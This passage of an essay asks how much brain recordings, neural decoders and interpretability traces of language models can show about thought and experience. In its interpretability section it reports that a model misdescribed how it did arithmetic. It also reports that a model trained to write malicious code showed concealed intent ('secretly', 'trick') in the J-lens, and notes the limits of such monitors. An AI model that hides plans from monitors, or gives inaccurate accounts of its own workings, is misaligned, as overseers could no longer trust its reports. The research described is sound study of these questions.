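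Researchers have tried to detect pain from the brain activity of people who cannot describe it. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* first checked that a pattern of brain activity linked to pain appeared in adults given the same sort of stimulus, then looked for it in infants. This order is sensible because adults can say what they feel. If an infant's brain shows the adult pattern, that is some evidence of pain, especially since infants also cry and pull away. But an infant's brain is still developing, so if the pattern were absent, it would be hard to know whether the infant felt no pain or felt it with a different pattern.

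### How close are these to V-waves?

The method for decoding Putnam's V-waves was simple, worked on people who had never helped to develop it, and produced coherent English, but no existing decoder has all three features.

The pain signature works on new people but yields only one number, so it resembles the "spike" that Putnam thought would convince nobody. The speech decoders produce English, but Kunz's team had to train them on recordings from each participant. Horikawa notes that the need for so much data from willing participants may currently protect people's privacy, but that better ways of aligning different brains could weaken this protection.

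Modern decoders also weaken Putnam's argument from coherence, which depended on a simple, fixed method of decoding. The large-vocabulary speech decoders use a language model that favours likely sequences of words, so they can turn a poor signal into a fluent sentence that the person never thought. Fluency is weaker evidence the more a decoder relies on its language model. *Brain-CLIPLM*, a recent attempt to decode text from EEG, recovers keywords and has a large language model build a sentence around them, so the evidence about the person is in the keywords.

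Researchers can address this by checking the output against something they know independently. Horikawa trained some decoders on captions with the words in random order, and their descriptions were incoherent, so the second program was not creating all the structure. Kunz's team compared the decoded numbers with the order people count in. But these checks work only with a known video or a predictable task. With an unprompted thought, only the thinker can confirm the output, and an X-worlder in pain would deny it.

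This is why decoders extend the evidence from behaviour without replacing it. Kunz's team started with words that people were visibly trying to say, then moved to words they had agreed to imagine, and finally to words they probably used while counting. The decoder had some success at each step, which is a reason to trust it on words slightly further from observable behaviour. Training Horikawa's decoders didn't require participants to describe the videos, but it assumed that they saw roughly what the caption writers saw. That assumption is safe for adults with normal sight, but much less safe for infants and animals, on whom Horikawa suggests using the method.

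An X-worlder might be easier to study than these problems suggest. X-worlders hide only their pain, so one of them might willingly take part in an experiment about shopping lists. Researchers could then train a speech decoder on that person's brain and test it on hundreds of harmless sentences. Kunz's decoder predicts speech sounds, so it could in principle output "I shall scream" without having been trained on those words. If this phrase kept appearing shortly after an injury, and the decoder rarely made mistakes of that kind on other topics, that would be good evidence of hidden pain. The X-worlder's best defence would be to stop putting the pain into words, and researchers would then have to rely on something like the pain signature.

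## Would a complete physical record show what the process is?

Investigators with a complete record of a brain or a computer, accurate down to every neuron or transistor, would still have to work out what process they had recorded. Sloman and Chrisley compare this to decompiling a program from its machine code. They think that this may be infeasible for a complicated virtual machine, and that the right description may need concepts the investigators don't have.

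### From voltages back to chess

A compiler turns a line of a chess program, such as "if the queen is under attack, look for a safe square", into a series of instructions to copy numbers, compare them and jump to other instructions. It usually discards the programmer's names, so nothing in the machine code is labelled "queen". Different source programs can also compile to the same machine code, so nobody can be certain of recovering the original text. An engineer can often recover equivalent code, partly because she already knows what each instruction does and how compilers tend to arrange them.

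Someone with only a physical record of a computer playing chess would have to find out which voltages count as signals, which groups of transistors store numbers and which of those numbers are instructions before they could begin to study how it plays. Nobody has a list of instructions for a brain, or a good reason to think one exists.

The investigators might also lack the concept of chess, perhaps because they come from a culture without board games. They could notice that one part of the memory holds 64 numbers, and they could use the laws of electronics to predict every later state of the machine. But they couldn't say that a bishop is pinned until they had worked out the rules. They might well manage this, because the rules of chess are few and strict, but an octopus's mental processes are unlikely to follow rules that simple.

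### A chip running Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods reveal how a brain works, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running video games.

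Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. This produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. They treated the three games as the chip's behaviours, and a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
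| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 1,565 that none needed, and some that only one game needed | No transistor is specialised for a particular game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | A few transistors that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination in larger groups | What the groups were doing |
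| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

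The second row is the most worrying for neuroscience, because researchers often infer what a brain region does from the abilities people lose when it is damaged. By the same reasoning, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be called a "Donkey Kong transistor". But it might belong to a circuit that adds numbers and that the other games did not need while starting up.

The test was somewhat unfair to the methods because the chip was only starting the games, with nobody playing them. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. They accept that brains differ from processors in many ways but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

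Still, the record contained enough information, since the simulation reproduced the chip's behaviour from its wiring alone. The analyses lacked concepts such as "register", "adder" and "instruction", which any student of electrical engineering could have supplied. Jonas and Kording say that if researchers had a way to guess the right structure of a brain, testing the guess would be reasonably easy, but there are far too many possible structures to try. This supports Sloman and Chrisley's point about missing concepts more than it supports the idea that decompiling is infeasible even for people who have the right concepts.

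### AND or OR?

Sometimes more than one description fits the same device. Take a component with two input wires and one output wire, each of which is at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. What the component computes depends on which voltage stands for 1:

| Voltages (inputs → output) | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
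| 0, 5 → 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5, 5 → 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the component is an AND gate. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Measuring the voltages more precisely would not help anyone choose between these descriptions.

A larger circuit can be less ambiguous than its parts. A full adder takes three one-digit binary numbers and outputs their total as a two-digit binary number. Given 1, 0 and 0, it outputs 01, which is binary for one. If we swap the meanings of the voltages throughout, the same input voltages represent 0, 1 and 1, and the same output voltages represent 10, which is binary for two. The circuit still adds correctly, although every AND gate in it now counts as an OR gate.

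A functionalist can reply that the two descriptions of the gate label the same causal structure. Suppose each input wire comes from a sensor that gives 5 volts when a door is shut. If one engineer says the output shows whether both doors are shut, and another says it shows whether at least one is open, both are describing the same fact. If pain is a state with certain causes and effects, relabelling the voltages won't remove it.

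The labels matter more when the question is what a process is *about*. If the component had no sensors, nothing in it would connect it with doors rather than windows. Strawson raises the same difficulty about a program that could model either the economy of Panama or the wind around the Outer Hebrides. A fuller record of the program's internal states would not solve it.

### The rock that runs every program

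Putnam and John Searle both argued that the problem is much worse than this. Searle claimed in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its moving molecules would match the program's structure. Putnam, a principal founder of functionalism, had argued more exactly in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock goes through the states of every simple automaton.

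A machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a second goes through A, B, A, B over four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over the same four seconds it goes through four different states, *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. If we define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B.

The same method works for a sequence of any length, including the sequence of states in an automaton that is supposed to be in pain. If being in pain consisted only of going through the right sequence, rocks would be in pain. A physical record would also provide no evidence of what a system was computing, because it would fit every program equally well.

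David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program specifies what would happen as well as what does happen. The two-state machine must go from A to B whenever it is in A. The definition for the rock covers only the four states that actually occurred, so it gives no reason to think the rock would still have followed the program if someone had warmed it slightly at the start.

Chalmers saw that this requirement is not quite enough. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with different starting positions would go through a predictable series of states from each position. With suitable definitions, it would meet the requirement for any automaton without inputs. He therefore added that the states must have parts. If a program has 20 on-off components, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and changing one must affect the others as the program specifies. A rock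 would do this only by an extraordinary coincidence. This stricter requirement has much in common with virtual machine functionalism, which also divides a mind into many states that affect one another.

This reply seems to defeat the claim that everything computes everything, but it still allows a system to compute more than one thing. The component with three wires meets Chalmers's requirements both as an AND gate and as an OR gate.

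A recording of every neuron's firing over an hour would show what happened in that hour, but not what the neurons would have done if one of them had behaved differently. To find that out, investigators would need to know how each neuron responds to the others, or be able to change one and watch the result.

### A record that nobody can unlock

Encryption could hide a process even from investigators who had the right concepts and a complete wiring diagram. IEEE's *What Is Homomorphic Encryption?* explains that homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry described a fully general version in his 2009 dissertation.

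In a toy example, someone wants a computer to add 7 and 5 without revealing either number. She adds a secret number to each, say 61 to the 7 and 84 to the 5, and keeps only the last two digits of each result, which gives 68 and 89. The computer adds these and keeps the last two digits, 57. Her secret numbers total 145, so she subtracts the last two digits of that total, 45, and gets 12. The computer has done her sum, but nobody could read the 7, the 5 or the 12 in its memory.

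The record in this example leaves the answer completely open, because 57 could stand for any total from 0 to 99, depending on the secret number. In real systems, the encrypted data and the public information about the system usually fix the answer, but nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time without the key. Designers often aim for a system that would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, which is around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second. Investigators could run tests on the encrypted data, for example to find out whether a chess program was about to lose its queen, but the results would also be encrypted.

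The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, asked what would follow if the encrypted process were a mind. The argument assumes that a computer running a suitable program, such as a simulation of a human brain, could be conscious. Suppose someone encrypts the program and keeps the key next to the computer. Anyone with the key can still read the results, which might include essays about consciousness, so it would be odd if encryption had removed the experience. The key could then be moved a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away, and it is hard to believe that the experience would stop at some particular distance. If destroying the key then ended the experience, the mind would depend on a distant event that makes no physical difference to the computer. jessicata concludes that an encrypted mind could be conscious with no key anywhere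 in the universe, and credits the original thought experiment to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

An observer who knew every physical fact about the present could not feasibly work out what this mind believed. jessicata infers that either the facts about the mind cannot be computed efficiently even from everything that is real, or reality has more computing power than physics includes, or it has more information. Either of the last two would make strict physicalism false. jessicata finds the first the least intuitive but is unsure what to think.

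The first option is more attractive than this suggests. J Bostock, who commented on the post, called it the most intuitive and saw no reason why something that knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. A comparison with arithmetic supports this view. The product of two enormous prime numbers determines what those numbers are, even if nobody can find them, and we don't conclude that the factors are something extra beyond the product. In the same way, physical facts could determine what an encrypted mind is thinking without giving anyone a practical way to find out. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for physical monitoring than for physicalism.

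The assumption that a computer could be conscious is probably the more doubtful step. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) also starts from a simplified form of homomorphic encryption, but argues that no algorithm could generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular human.

A rule against excessively complicated translations could exclude the rock without excluding the encrypted mind, even though in both cases the mental description depends on a strange way of translating physical states. The translation for the rock is a list that grows with every second of the process, and whoever writes it has to know the whole sequence in advance. An encryption key stays the same length however long the program runs, and it also works on states that nobody has predicted.

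None of this gives much reason to expect encrypted thoughts in animals. Different parts of a brain have to use one another's signals quickly, and hiding those signals from outside observers would have given animals no obvious evolutionary advantage. The example mostly shows a limit on what investigators could learn about a machine whose builder wanted to conceal something.

### Rhymes and sums in a language model

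Language models are a good test of how much an investigator can learn from a complete record. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, long lists of numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer changes them. Engineers can copy all of these numbers, but training, rather than a programmer, set the billions of values that determine what each layer does, so even the designers have to investigate how the model works.

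In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a replacement network that imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which become active only for a recognisable topic, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model responded to a particular prompt.

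In one example, the model correctly answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. But traces can be misleading, as with the transistors that tracked brightness, so the team tested this one by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

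This is better evidence than Jonas and Kording got from removing transistors. Damaging a system can change its behaviour for many reasons, so a wrong answer alone would have shown only that the Texas features mattered somehow. The researchers used their interpretation to predict a specific new answer, which random damage would have been very unlikely to produce.

The team used the same method to study how the model writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The rabbit features also helped to produce the word "like", which comes before the rhyme. When the researchers added features for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen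 word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The features for "habit" were active, but the word never appeared in the poem. This is a small example of unexpressed processing that a reader could not have known about from the text. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

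The record can also contradict a model's account of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two sets of features in parallel. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to give this explanation from human writing, and had learned to do the addition separately.

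The features for adding 6 and 9 also became active when the model had to complete the publication date of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the features do the addition. Investigators who used the model's own account of its arithmetic to calibrate their instruments would have looked for a carried 1 that wasn't there. Brain researchers who train decoders on people's reports face a similar risk.

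These are the team's best examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The replacement network is also an imperfect copy of the model, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information from one token to another. The researchers had access to every number in the model but still couldn't explain most of its computation.

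### Thinking about oranges

In July 2026, several of the same researchers, with others at Anthropic, published a method for finding words that a model is disposed to produce but may never output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a small change in the model's internal state, *h*, at one layer would affect its final layer, both at the current token, *t*, and at later ones, *t*′:

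*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*)

They averaged this over 1,000 texts so that *J* would reflect a state's usual effect rather than its effect in one unusual context. To read a new state, a researcher multiplies it by *J* and applies the model's normal procedure for choosing a word, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. High-scoring tokens are the ones that the state would tend to make the model say, now or later, in an average context.

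One experiment resembles the test in which patients imagine playing tennis. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence, and in the middle of "crookedly" the J-lens gave "orange" the highest score at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones. Without such instructions, these words almost never appeared. When they told the model to ignore a topic, the topic's name appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

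The team also altered the model's internal patterns, much as in the study of Haiku. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Over 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

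Gurnee's team also tested whether the swap changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8". They swapped the patterns for the answers as well, and found that the spider swap took effect earlier in the model, by a median of about 17% of its depth. If the spider pattern had worked only through the part of the "8" pattern it contained, the two swaps should have taken effect at about the same depth.

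Other results show how easily a reading could mislead someone who didn't intervene, because a word can appear in the J-lens whether or not it affects the output. When the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever they asked the model to do. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, with or without the swap.

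The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens unless the researchers asked a question that required the count. An investigator who relied on the J-lens alone would have concluded that the model wasn't counting.

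Gurnee and colleagues think the method could help find intentions that a model's output conceals. For example, in a model they had trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-lens. They don't claim the method would catch every hidden plan. A harmful habit might become as automatic as breaking lines, and a plan might involve a concept with no single-token name. The J-lens also lists words without showing how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts.

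### When every explanation fits

An intervention shows that a description captures something about how a system works, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions that would do as well. Using the J-lens involves choosing between descriptions, because there are more word patterns than dimensions in the model's internal state. A state can therefore be broken down into word patterns in many ways, just as a walker's position north-east of her house can be described as some distance north plus some distance east, or as a single distance north-east. Gurnee and colleagues prefer breakdowns that use only a few patterns, usually no more than 25. This preference is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the recorded numbers.

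In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations of how networks computed simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Complete access to a network did not lead to a single explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several different algorithms could pass the usual causal tests.

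In the same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may translate between the two in any way they like. They also found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and networks with random, untrained values, which could not do the task. Such matches are possible because the translation is flexible enough to do the algorithm's computation itself. This is the same problem as Putnam's rock, except that the match survives a kind of intervention.

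In another 2025 study, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a standard method for finding interpretable features to language models whose weights they had set at random. By the usual automatic measures, the features were about as easy to interpret as those in trained models. The input text has plenty of structure, and some of it evidently survives random processing. A feature that responds to words about Texas is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about Texas.

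The interventions on Claude are stronger evidence than this. A network with random values doesn't encode the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, so relabelling won't make it produce that answer when someone activates a feature. Lindsey's team also chose their labels before measuring the effects of the interventions, and used each feature in the same way across experiments. Putnam's scientists similarly fixed their method for decoding V-waves before applying it to X-worlders. A translation fixed in advance can fail, so its success counts in its favour.

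There may still be other good descriptions of what happened between "Dallas" and "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so "it worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is true but incomplete. When several correct descriptions predict the same effects, the choice between them doesn't matter for many purposes, but it matters a good deal if one describes a mental process and another doesn't.

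### What a trace leaves out about experience

So far, the evidence from language models concerns information processing. The title of the J-lens paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a brain makes it widely available for reasoning, report and other uses. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words in the J-lens are available in a similar way, and link this to access consciousness. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

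In one experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness, then removed the patterns with the highest J-lens scores from some of the early layers where the J-lens gives readable results. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became detached and mechanical. The same change appeared when a model described another person's feelings, such as those of someone opening a letter from a friend they hadn't heard from in years. Removing the patterns reduced the models' tendency to write about experience in general, so we would expect their descriptions of themselves to become detached whether or not they had experiences of their own.

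Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on the paper. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had developed a leading version of the workspace theory with a colleague, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the research was still changing while they reviewed it, partly in response to their questions. Another article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on a publicly available model and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

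More data of the same kind would probably not change this. Two researchers could agree about every number in the model, the effects of every intervention and the best description of the processing, but still disagree about whether such processing is enough for experience or whether experience requires a living brain. If it does require a living brain, a program has no experience for a trace to reveal. To settle their disagreement, the researchers would need evidence about which physical processes accompany experience, and currently only people who can say what they feel can provide it with much authority.

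## Could there be experiences that their own subject cannot report?

Researchers usually trust people to say what they are feeling. A man may be wrong about why he is irritable, but it is hard to see how he could have a splitting headache without knowing it. In *Hidden Qualia*, however, Shiller argues that each of us may well have experiences that we can never notice. If he is right, a scan could in principle detect something in a person's experience that the person would sincerely deny.

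### Hidden qualia

Shiller defines a hidden quale as a felt quality that introspection doesn't lead its owner to form any belief about. It is part of what it is like to be that person, and may be as vivid as a toothache, but they can't tell that it is there, so they can't report it. It may still affect what they do.

The argument assumes first that experiences really have felt qualities, and second that having such a quality doesn't consist, even partly, in believing that one has it. Shiller admits that both assumptions are controversial. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, rejects the first, arguing that the idea of phenomenal consciousness is incoherent. David Rosenthal has long rejected the second, holding that a state is conscious only if its owner has a suitable thought about it. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) denies that mental qualities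 are conscious by their nature, which would allow a quality of red to exist in someone's brain without anyone experiencing it.

Shiller gives four arguments that hidden qualia are possible. The first is that some qualia are already partly hidden. During a good lecture, you may hear the air conditioning without forming any belief about it until you turn your attention to it. Some experiences are harder to notice than others, and it would be arbitrary to set a level of difficulty beyond which experience is impossible. The second argument applies the same reasoning to beliefs about experiences. Looking at a rose might make you certain that you are experiencing rose-red, or leave you with a slight inkling that you are experiencing some colour, and no level of detail or confidence seems to be the minimum an experience requires.

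Neither argument is very strong. One substance might take a minute to dissolve and another a million years, and there is no natural cutoff between them. But it doesn't follow that a substance could be soluble and never dissolve under any conditions.

The third argument, from animals, is better. Many philosophers think that a hen can feel pain but cannot form beliefs about her own experiences, perhaps because she lacks the concepts. Her pain is then hidden in Shiller's sense. But it also makes her limp, so the example supports experience without introspection, not experience that the rest of the animal can't use. The last argument relies on Hume's dictum that distinct things have no necessary connections. If an experience and a belief about it are distinct, either could exist without the other. This follows almost immediately from the second assumption, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts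 that assumption.

Shiller compares introspection with eyesight to argue that hidden qualia probably exist. Humans can't see ultraviolet light or very small objects, because seeing them didn't help our ancestors enough. Brains don't automatically produce beliefs about their own states either, and knowing about every quale would probably have been useless, so it would be surprising if introspection missed nothing. However, we know from instruments that ultraviolet light exists, but the limits of introspection show only that we would probably miss some qualia if there were kinds it wasn't built to find.

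Shiller suggests five such kinds:

| Kind of hidden quale | Possible source | Why its owner wouldn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | The cerebellum, which uses sensory information to guide movement | It has few connections with the areas that form beliefs |
| Duplicate | The two hemispheres, which process much of the same sensory information | Knowing that an experience came in a pair would be no use |
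| Static | Random firing in neurons that normally produce experience | A good introspective system would filter it out |
| Sleep | Neurons that stay active in deep sleep | Memory, and perhaps introspection, isn't working |
| Constant | Basic brain processes that never stop | A feeling that never changes gives no new reason to act |

He argues that if each kind has a modest chance of existing, it is fairly probable that at least one does. If each of the five had an independent 10% chance, the probability would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But the five are not independent, because they all depend on experience being possible without introspection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is, and that each kind then independently has a 50% chance of existing. Each kind still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19%. Someone who is confident that experience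 requires access should not be persuaded by the number of kinds.

Ordinary evidence against a particular kind of unreportable experience is weak. People with severe damage to the cerebellum move clumsily but don't usually say that their experience has shrunk. This is a good reason to think the cerebellum contributes little to the experiences people can report, but if the damage had also removed an experience they could never report, they wouldn't have reported the loss.

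Shiller argues that looking inward and finding nothing doesn't justify the belief that we have no hidden qualia, using an example based on one by the philosopher Ernest Sosa. When you glance at a grid of grey dots, it may be true that none of them is a particular shade, but you aren't justified in believing this until you have checked. To check for hidden qualia, you would have to direct your attention to them, which you can't do. David Chalmers has proposed that some beliefs about experience are specially justified because they contain the experience itself. A belief that an experience is absent can't be justified this way, because there is no experience for it to contain.

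This is a good defence of Shiller's more modest conclusion that introspection can't rule out hidden qualia, though a theory of consciousness still might. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller* (2017), he suggested that hidden qualia could be impossible if an experience arises only when the brain connects a perceptual process to a model of itself. He also distinguished hidden qualia from the experiences of a second subject in the same skull. If the cerebellum itself felt pain, the pain would belong to another subject, whereas a hidden quale is part of *your* experience. It isn't clear how a brain recording could distinguish the two.

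### Four letters or twelve?

Ned Block's puzzle is that all our evidence about experience seems to come from experiences that people can access. He illustrates it with a patient known as G.K., whose brain injury stopped him from noticing an object on his left when there was another on his right. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, an area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported one. His denial fits two explanations. He may have had an experience of the face without knowing it, or the activity may produce an experience only when other areas are also active, and those may be the areas he needs for noticing the face.

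We are confident about the composition of water even in places too distant for their light ever to have reached us, because our access to water is obviously no part of what water is. We can't assume at the start that experience is likewise separate from our access to it, but Block argues that we don't have to. Scientists can compare whole theories, and if the theory that best explains all the data treats experience and access as separate, that is a reason to believe they are.

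His main data come from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people 12 letters and numbers, in three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they could see all or almost all of them, but could name only about four. He then played a tone just after the display vanished, high for the top row, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. People could now name all or almost all the characters in whichever row the tone picked out. Since they didn't know in advance which row it would be, information about nearly all 12 must have been available when the tone sounded.

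In 2003, Rogier Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and asked whether one of them had turned. When a line pointed to the relevant rectangle only after the rectangles had reappeared, people performed as though they had kept track of four. When the line appeared during the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the first display had gone, they performed as though they had kept track of between six and seven.

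An image lingering in the eye can't explain all such effects. Block describes an experiment in which each eye saw a different pattern of dots, and a square seemed to stand out in depth when the brain combined them. A signal from one eye lasted about 80 milliseconds, but the experience of depth lasted about 300 milliseconds. The retina can't be responsible for the longer duration, because each retina receives light through only one eye.

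Block concludes that people experience more than the four or so items that working memory can hold. This fits a theory he shares with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, in which signals passing back and forth between visual areas are enough for experience, but access also requires them to reach the frontal cortex. Activity at the back of the brain could then produce experiences of many letters, while signals about only a few reached the front.

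Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), instead explain the results by proposing that people are conscious of a few letters and of the *presence* of others. On this account, the brain stores the identities of the others unconsciously, and the tone brings some of them into consciousness before they fade. They point out that people often overestimate how much they see. When experimenters slipped letter-like shapes into a Sperling display, participants still claimed to have seen only letters. In another experiment, readers didn't notice when a computer replaced every word on the page except the one they were looking at with Xs.

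These results show that people can be wrong about the detail in their experience, so it is risky to accept their claim to have seen all 12 letters. They don't show that people experienced only four, because someone might see a shape clearly and still mistake it for a letter. Even if Block's interpretation is right, the experiment doesn't reveal an experience that its subject could never report, since the right tone would have made any letter reportable. Block accepts this, and in his 2007 article he uses the experiment only to argue that the brain's machinery for experience differs at least somewhat from its machinery for access.

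### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett also argue that no experiment could do better. They imagine surgeons who isolate the brain areas that process colour without altering the activity inside them. The isolated areas respond normally to a red apple but can't send signals to the areas for attention, memory, emotion or language. The rest of the visual system works as before, so the patient recognises the apple, but after looking at it carefully insists that it has no colour. If red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does.

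According to theories like Block's, the patient's brain still has everything needed for an experience of red, even though the patient denies having one. Cohen and Dennett argue that if this denial can't refute such a theory, nothing can, so the theory lies outside science. They apply this argument to any theory that separates experience from function, because one can always imagine isolating the brain activity it identifies with experience from the rest of the brain.

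They add that connecting the isolated areas to a loudspeaker wouldn't help. A simple speaker would stay silent, because the colour areas lack the abilities needed to choose and form a sentence. A more sophisticated device might report seeing red, but by supplying those abilities it would create the conditions for consciousness, so its report would not be evidence about the areas on their own.

Cohen and Dennett's view differs from behaviourism in accepting that a completely paralysed patient can be conscious, because the patient can still attend to sounds and remember them, and could act on them if the paralysis lifted.

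One reply is that the patient's denial doesn't show whether the colour areas still produce an experience. The denial comes from parts of the brain that no longer receive anything from those areas, so the patient would deny seeing red either way. By the same reasoning, nobody can check Cohen and Dennett's own claim that the colour areas produce no experience, so any objection the experiment raises to the opposing view also applies to theirs.

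Block's comparison with water suggests another reply, that a theory well supported by cases researchers can examine can also have consequences for cases they can't. This is true, but in the cases they can examine, experience and access nearly always occur together. A theory that separates them has to explain those cases better than its rivals do, and none has clearly done so yet.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (*On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, 2025) try to end the dispute by changing the definitions. They treat access and the right sort of sensory content as two necessary conditions for consciousness, so the activity in the isolated colour areas counts as unconscious. Phillips calls this "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". Block's claim that experience can occur without access may be false, but a definition can't show this. Even with the new definitions,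 we would still want to know whether the activity in those areas involves any experience.

### Watching the eyes instead

A less ambitious approach is to study experiences that people could report but don't. When someone presses a button to report what they see, a brain recording also includes the activity involved in deciding, remembering the instructions and moving a finger. No-report experiments try to remove this extra activity by inferring what the person sees from something other than a report.

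In 2014, Stefan Frässle and colleagues did this with binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye sees a different image. People usually see one image for a few seconds and then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. The researchers used patterns drifting in opposite directions, because the eyes involuntarily follow whichever pattern the person currently sees. They first checked the eye movements against button presses, then tracked the switches from eye movements alone. Without the button presses, the frontal activity that accompanied each switch on fMRI fell sharply, while activity in visual and parietal areas remained.

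In a 2012 EEG study, Michael Pitts and colleagues changed the task instead. People looked for a dimming disc while short lines in the middle of the screen occasionally formed a square. About half of them didn't notice the squares at first. After the researchers asked about the shapes, everyone saw them in the next round, although the task was still to watch the discs. The researchers were looking for the P3b, a large brain wave that begins around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and that some theorists had taken as a sign of consciousness. It appeared only when the squares became the target of the task, not when people merely saw them. An earlier, smaller wave distinguished people who saw the squares from people who didn't.

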